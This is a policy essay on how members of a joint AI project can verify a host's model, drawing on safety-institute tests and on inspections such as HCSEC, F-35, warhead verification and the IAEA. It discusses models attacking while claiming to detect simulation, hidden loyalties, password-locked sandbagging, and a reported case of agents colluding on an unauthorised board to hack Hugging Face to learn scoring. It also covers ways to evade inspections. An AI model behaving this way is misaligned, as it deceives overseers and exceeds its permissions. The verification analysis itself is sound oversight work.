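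Cutting off the internet would make tests safer but less realistic, and the model might behave differently if it noticed. Researchers at the institute replayed the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

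Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. B should insist on this rule, because otherwise the host could dismiss any bad result by saying that the model had detected the test.

### Which doubts an institute can answer

Institutes are best at answering doubts about *safety*. In 2024 the British institute's priorities were misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on people and society; autonomous action; and the strength of safeguards. Bad medical advice would come under effects on society, but B would have to add questions in its own languages and questions about its own hospitals.

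If the host gave an institute a hash of the weights, the institute could settle doubts about the *identity* of the version it tested. B would still need reruns or proofs to check that its ministries later got answers from the same model.

None of the 2024 priorities clearly covers a *hidden loyalty*, though an institute with enough access could look for one using the methods from the auditing experiments. But the model might recognise the institute. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures. A model loyal to the host could behave well whenever it recognised a member's testers and favour the host otherwise.

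B learns almost nothing about *diversion* or *withholding* from testing, because an institute sees only the models it receives. Anthropic had announced Mythos 5.1, so the British knew in September that they were missing it, but a host would not announce a better version that it was keeping secret.

Delegating a test can weaken *confidentiality*. If B sends ministry files to another member's institute for use in a test that runs over the host's connection, two foreign governments may see the files instead of one.

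### Whether to believe another member's result

Suppose B has no institute, but another member, C, does. C tests the model and reports that it is safe. B has to consider whether C's testers were competent and had enough access, and whether C had a reason to avoid criticizing the host.

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer. The British institute's record is fairly reassuring. It published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra four days after the White House request became public, when annoying OpenAI was riskiest. It also disclosed its own mistakes in July. But criticising a company is easier than accusing an ally's government, so B can't assume that C would be as frank about the host.

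The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from 2024, is the closest thing to a system for sharing results. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they met in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guide to best practice.

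The network has also run joint tests. One examined whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which does not list the US as a participant. Another, in July 2025, tested AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

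The language exercise was partly meant to make results more consistent across testers. B has a direct interest in this, because a clean result from C in English may not hold for B's ministries. B could also contribute native speakers, whom C lacks, to translate the questions and judge the answers.

Two honest institutes can easily get different results from the same model. AISI says the new guide covers how testers generate answers and how they score them, since differences in either can make results hard to compare. AISI has also found that the measured ability of AI agents changes when testers let them use more computing power. So if C stopped its agents early to save money, it might report that the model could not carry out a cyberattack that the model would have completed in another institute's test.

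Chance causes disagreements too. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose on 10% of medical questions, and two institutes each ask 200 questions drawn at random. One could report 7% and the other 12% without either making a mistake. With 2,000 questions each, a gap of more than two percentage points would be unusual. B should ask how large a test was before it treats a disagreement as a sign of dishonesty.

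If C shared the questions, settings, answers and grading as well as its conclusion, B could regrade some of the answers or ask for the same questions to be run again. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive details such as weapons questions or successful ways round the safeguards. B's experts could read those details at C's institute.

The members could also test how well C's institute finds flaws. An independent team could plant a flaw in a copy of an open model, as in the auditing games, and give it to the institute along with a few clean copies. If C's testers missed the flaw or reported one in a clean copy, B would know to trust their verdict on the shared model less.

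### One shared institute, rotating testers or duplicate tests

The members could set up one institute together. This would suit small states, which may not find enough experts to staff their own, and all members would get the same report at the same time. But the institute's blind spots would affect every member, and the host could stop all outside testing by shutting out a single body. If members' votes depended on how much they paid, as in MacAskill's plan, the host might also end up controlling the institute that was supposed to test it.

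Alternatively, members could take turns, with a random draw choosing the tester for each version. In a project of five states, four could test the host's model. If one of the four were a close ally of the host, the draw would pick that ally one time in four. The draw should come after the host commits to a hash of the model, so that the host can't prepare a version for a particular tester. The disadvantage is that each new team would have to learn the model afresh, and B's own testers would see only one version in four on average.

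Duplicate tests give B the best protection against a mistaken or dishonest report. If each of two institutes has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. In practice their errors will overlap. Many testers may use the same software, such as Inspect, which the British institute publishes for anyone to use. A model that can detect one institute's tests may also detect the other's. Institutes running a duplicate test should therefore choose their questions and methods separately and submit their results before seeing each other's.

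Joint tests by the British and American institutes provide less reassurance than two independent tests would. In July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. Neither government had much reason to protect that developer. Separate reports by two institutes on a model from one of their own countries would be more informative.

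Duplicating every test would double the work for the host and the amount of audit output leaving its site. The members could use a shared institute for minor updates and require a second, separate test for the first version and for any large jump in ability. B should keep a small team in either case. The team could write secret questions for each test and read the transcripts to check whether the institute's conclusions matched the model's answers.

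## What on-site inspectors have achieved where the owner kept the technology

A safety institute can examine only the model it receives, while an inspector in the host's building can also count chips, read logs and question the people who run the machines. No state has stationed inspectors at another state's AI project, but outsiders have inspected telecoms software, mock warheads, uranium plants and, for six days in 2026, the records of an AI company. The owner kept the technology in each case, so these inspections give B some idea of what an inspector can establish and what an owner is likely to withhold.

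### Huawei's source code in Banbury

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the equipment it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the British government vetted its staff of about 40 to the standard it sets for its intelligence services. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which usually took six months. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

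The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, but phone networks run binaries, the files compiled from that code. The centre therefore had to rebuild each binary and compare it with Huawei's, as B would for an enclave's software. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the complete code, which it appears to have supplied from 2017.

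The complete code wasn't enough either. Huawei's build computers were full of leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could turn the same source into different binaries. By the end of 2018 the centre had matched source to binary for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could use the matched version. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its 2019 report that it was "not possible to be confident" that the code the centre had read was the code running in British networks. The centre matched eight builds in 2019, nine years after it opened, but only as a special project for Britain.

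The 2019 report said that the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects the staff had found. It also warned that a match between source code and binary is no evidence that the code is secure. Huawei's rotating chairman went further than the report in his response, saying it showed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei 2019).

The centre was much better at finding faults. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and sent its results to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a fault was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details until Britain had protected itself. B should ask for the same exception, because a host that learns immediately what B has found can remove the evidence.

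The centre still depended on Huawei for what it examined. In 2020 the hardware arrived late for six of its nine requests, and a contractual matter limited the government's choice of products to examine, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Sanctions by a third country, the United States, also delayed the centre's purchases of testing tools and led Huawei to redesign its products with other components. In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027, partly because its experts doubted that they could still vouch for the new products.

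B's inspectors could check the weights more easily than the British could check Huawei's software, because they can hash the file directly instead of rebuilding it. The software around the weights, which includes filters, hidden instructions and the program that serves answers, is more like Huawei's and may change every few days. The British also had the deployed equipment in their own country and could copy the binary from it, while B's ministries receive only answers.

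### What F-35 partners got instead of the source code

The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's model for an AI partnership, shows what partners can get by bargaining. Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway helped pay for the aircraft's development. The US kept the source code, which was about 8 million lines long according to The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009).

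Britain objected that it needed to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American involvement, and threatened to cancel plans to buy as many as 138 of them. Tony Blair and George Bush announced an agreement in principle in May 2006. The dispute resumed that December. *U.S. Refuses to Hand Over Fighter Source Code to UK*, a Slashdot post by the user orbitalia, quoted a press report on it and described a British "Plan B", probably buying more Eurofighters.

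Britain stayed in the F-35 programme on the basis of agreements reached in 2006. In 2009, a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes* reports that the British defence ministry replied that it was confident of receiving the data it needed for "operational sovereignty". Both statements can be true, because the data a country needs to operate an aircraft is different from the code that controls it.

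Britain, Australia and Canada now share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Jennings (2023) reports that it develops and checks mission data files, which the F-35 uses to recognise radars and other threats. The three countries can therefore update these files without waiting for the Americans. But the laboratory is on an American base, and *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025) reports that even Britain still lacks full access to the source code and core technologies. Hunt also mentions recent rumours of an American "kill switch" in the aircraft. There is no public evidence of one, but partners can't rule it out for themselves without reading the code.

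A host might offer B a similar deal, such as a laboratory on the project's premises where B could write its own instructions for the model and test them on its own files. That would make the model more useful to B's ministries but would not help B detect a hidden loyalty in the weights. Britain's threat to leave was most effective before it had bought any aircraft, so B should settle its inspectors' access before its ministries come to rely on the model.

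### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could help to verify that another country had dismantled one. Inspectors who took detailed measurements of a warhead would learn how to build it, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing that knowledge with them. For a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norway pretended to own nuclear weapons, Britain sent the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, Norwegians were the inspectors.

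The two countries also designed an information barrier together, a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only whether it meets criteria both sides have accepted. A detector inside records gamma rays, whose energies depend on the material in the container. A small computer compares them with the criteria, then turns on a green light for a match or a red one for a failure.

The host feared that the box would store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors feared that a hidden switch would make it show a green light for an empty container. Whichever side supplies the box, the other worries more. The usual remedy is to design the box jointly and build several identical copies from simple parts. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. A host that tampered with one box in ten would probably escape detection, but there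 would be only a one in ten chance that the inspectors used that box for the measurement.

Inspectors can't dismantle the measuring device after it has been used, because it might still contain secrets. The bigger problem for B is that this remedy needs components simple enough to compare, so it would suit a monitoring device but not the advanced chips that run the model.

The exercises also did not settle how the inspectors could confirm that the object in the container was a real warhead at the start. They could seal it and follow it through dismantlement, but a decoy with the right material would also have passed. B faces the same problem with a yes-or-no check of logs that the host selects.

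### Inspectors' names, seals and cameras at the IAEA

The IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear sites, has the longest record of inspecting technology that stays with its owner. The agency must propose each inspector to a state by name before that person can work there, and the state can refuse. This procedure, called *designation*, lets a state weaken inspections without stopping them. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The agency said they included about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. A joint project should therefore limit the host to a few refusals of named inspectors, and keep the current inspector in place until a replacement arrives.

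*Managed access* works much the same way in nuclear inspections as in chemical ones. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have accepted, a state can shield commercial secrets or details that would help someone make a weapon, but it must still let the agency establish that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Operators of uranium enrichment plants have worked under a similar arrangement since the 1980s. They admit inspectors to the centrifuge halls within about two hours of a request, which leaves time to cover sensitive parts but not to change the pipework. The inspectors look for signs that the plant is making weapons-grade uranium, and they don't need to learn how a centrifuge works to do so.

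The agency relies on seals and cameras between visits. A traditional metal seal has a pattern of marks inside that the agency photographs beforehand. When an inspector brings the seal back, specialists compare it with the photograph, so they can detect a replacement even if it looks perfect from the outside. The seal shows whether someone opened the container, but it can't prevent them from doing so. Cameras record what happens between visits, as long as the state leaves them running. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of them, and the agency could not reconstruct what it had missed.

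The inspectors could not be at every facility all the time. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of a little over two per facility, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. B would have one main site to watch and could keep someone there all the time.

### What states have written into inspection clauses

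In the same June 2026 study from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other in 95% of cases, and an international institution supplies the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplies them in 47.4% of cases.

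Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten clauses that protect a state's own means of observation, such as satellites, come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The study recommends including such protection in an AI treaty with many members. B should want this protection too, because satellite images are one of the few ways to look for data centres that the host hasn't declared.

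These counts show what states agreed to, not how well the inspections worked. A five-state project falls between the two groups. It is small enough for members to send their own inspectors, but if four did so separately, the host would have four teams in its building. The host would find a joint team with one inspector from each member easier to accept, and its findings harder to dismiss as one government's politics.

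The study's first case closely resembles a permanent inspection post at an AI project. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Guarding exits works well for something as large as a missile, but less well for model weights, which fit on a few disks and can also leave through a cable.

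The IAEA combines inspections with other evidence to draw its conclusions about a state. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools the agency uses, which cover what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what the agency learns from open sources or other governments. Analysts compare all three, so a state that lies in its reports also has to make the lie consistent with the seals, satellite images and trade records.

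Krawec considers three of the tools for use in AI and rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible and voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible. The third, an itemised list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the agency's lists of nuclear material, is rated low because no authority exists that could demand one. A joint project could largely solve that problem, since its founding treaty could require the host to submit the list. The list is the most valuable of the three tools for B, because without it an inspector doesn't know how many chips should be in the building.

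### METR's six days at OpenAI

The nearest thing to an on-site inspection of AI took place in the summer of 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found and how OpenAI limited their work. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another non-profit.

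The inspectors had access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and to about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. From this they established that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. No outsider could have learned this by sending questions to the model.

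The two sides had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. The extra time changed the results. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team received a much broader set of 1,196 only on the third visit. Until then, it had thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but the name belonged to an agent.

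The broader set allowed a check that B's inspectors could copy. The team picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched its records for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period. Random checks between two sets of records make it risky for an owner to leave out awkward records, because the owner must also remove every trace of them from the other files.

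OpenAI kept control of much else:

- The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The team could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a broader pattern.
- The team could not query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
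- The team had to ask for data and could not search OpenAI's systems itself.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and hid some figures to protect its intellectual property.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the shorter period. Both periods ended before the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

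Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. B's inspectors would need an AI assistant too, and it should not be the host's model or one closely related to it. They could run their own on the small trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose.

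Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and took no payment. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. B's inspectors would feel similar pressure if the host could end their access at any time. If a treaty guaranteed that access, they could write a critical report and return for a second visit without relying on the host's goodwill.

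### A resident inspector's week

If the members keep a joint team at the project all year, staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people once holidays are included. A cheaper team would work office hours and rely on seals, cameras and power meters at night.

On Monday, B's inspector checks *identity*. She picks a few servers at random, has their copies of the weights hashed on a computer the members control, and compares the results with the hash from the last audit. She does the same for the filters, hidden instructions and serving software. If anything has changed, the host has to show her the update and the reason for it.

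On Tuesday, the inspectors check the chips and usage logs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared list, read the chips' activity logs and look for tampering. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one gap. At two minutes a chip, the check would take one person ten hours, or three people an afternoon.

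The inspector then draws up a balance of chip-hours, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. A site with 10,000 chips has 1.68 million chip-hours a week. Suppose the logs show 1.15 million for the members' queries, 380,000 for training and research, 40,000 for tests, and 100,000 for chips that were idle or broken. That leaves 10,000 chip-hours, equal to about 60 chips running all week, which the host has to explain. The inspector also checks the "idle" hours against the power readings, since a working chip uses far more electricity than an idle one.

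On Wednesday the host tests a new version, and the inspector watches the evaluation. She checks that the instructions match the agreed plan and that nobody stops a run because it is going badly. She also counts the runs. If the host's report lists three but the usage log contains twelve, she asks to see the other nine.

The inspector spends Thursday on interviews. She might ask a night-shift technician which jobs have priority, or a researcher why the training log has a two-day gap. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well because they have a long history and can test many kinds of claims. People who answer honestly need protection, because the host's security service may know who spoke to her. She should routinely interview many people so that no single conversation attracts attention, and do so without a host official in the room.

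The inspector does all her reading in a room with no network connection, printer or phone. Her notes stay in a safe that opens only with both her key and the host's. The staff in Banbury worked under a similar rule, so when the pandemic limited how many people could be in the secure building, the centre's product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020. On Friday the team writes its report in the same room, and the host has an agreed time to ask for the removal of technical secrets. If the two sides disagree, the report should at least state that the host removed something and what kind of information it was, as METR tried to do in its report.

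### Finding diversion and withholding

An inspector in the host's data centre can look for diversion, which testing the model can't reveal, by checking user accounts, network records and power readings and by interviewing the staff who were on shift. The host can falsify any one of these sources fairly easily, but to hide diversion it has to falsify all of them consistently.

The weekly balance is too coarse to reveal a small amount of secret use. An intelligence service that ran the model on one server with eight chips, ten hours a night for five nights, would use only 400 chip-hours, which are easy to miss among 10,000 unexplained ones. To catch this, the inspector would need luck, an informant or a complete list of who connected to which machine. She would be much more likely to notice if the host regularly diverted a tenth of the site's computing capacity.

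*Withholding* can mean secretly training a stronger model or keeping back a better version of the shared one, and inspectors are much better placed to find the first. If training a stronger model takes 10,000 chips for two months, it uses 14.4 million chip-hours. At 10,000 unexplained chip-hours a week, the host would need almost 28 years to hide that training at the declared site. But it could give the shared model some extra training in a single week's unexplained chip-hours and keep the result for itself. It could also keep a password like those of the sandbagging models, without using any extra computing.

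A host that wanted to train a better model in secret would probably do it elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues list signs that other states can look for from outside, such as heat on satellite images, unusual electricity use and chip imports. They also list ways to hide these signs, including building underground and cooling with a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many smaller sites. The inspector can help by checking that chips delivered to the project are still there.

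The inspector's evidence is still limited by her access. Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs and hidden hardware as the obvious ways to evade a data-centre inspection. After a year of clean inspections, B could say that its inspectors had found no unexplained use of the chips they could count, which is more than it could learn from any remote test.

### The espionage objection

The host will reasonably object that inspectors may carry away research secrets. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, but a good engineer can remember that a certain mixture of training data works or that a promising method failed. Either fact could save a competitor months of work, and no search at the exit would find it. OpenAI's redactions, which hid even part of an agent's name, suggest that companies take this risk seriously.

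Inspections have also been abused. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to listen to Iraqi communications. The inspectors had found important parts of Iraq's hidden weapons programmes, but the reports made it easier for Iraq to describe all the inspectors as spies. If B used its inspectors this way, every member could lose the right to audit.

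AI makes the problem worse because rival developers want to hire the best inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, and that of senior frontier AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million. A project would have to pay much more than existing inspectorates, and could make part of the pay conditional on a waiting period before joining another developer. It should not copy the chemical weapons organisation's seven-year limit on service, which the same researchers blame for a loss of expertise.

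An inspector can do most of her work without learning the valuable secrets. She can account for the chip-hours without knowing what the training code does, just as an IAEA inspector can check an enrichment plant without learning to build a centrifuge. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting access so that inspectors can rule out an unauthorised training run without seeing exactly what the chips are working on. The host could give a job a general label, such as "training, shared model", and disclose the details only if the chip-hours don't add up.

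This works less well for finding a hidden loyalty, because the training data and code are both the best evidence and the most valuable secrets. The members could instead use a small, separate team with no ties to any national AI laboratory, or let an AI auditor in a jointly guarded room read the data and flag suspicious examples. The host could reasonably insist on vetting the team, but B should insist in return that the host can't choose who is on it.
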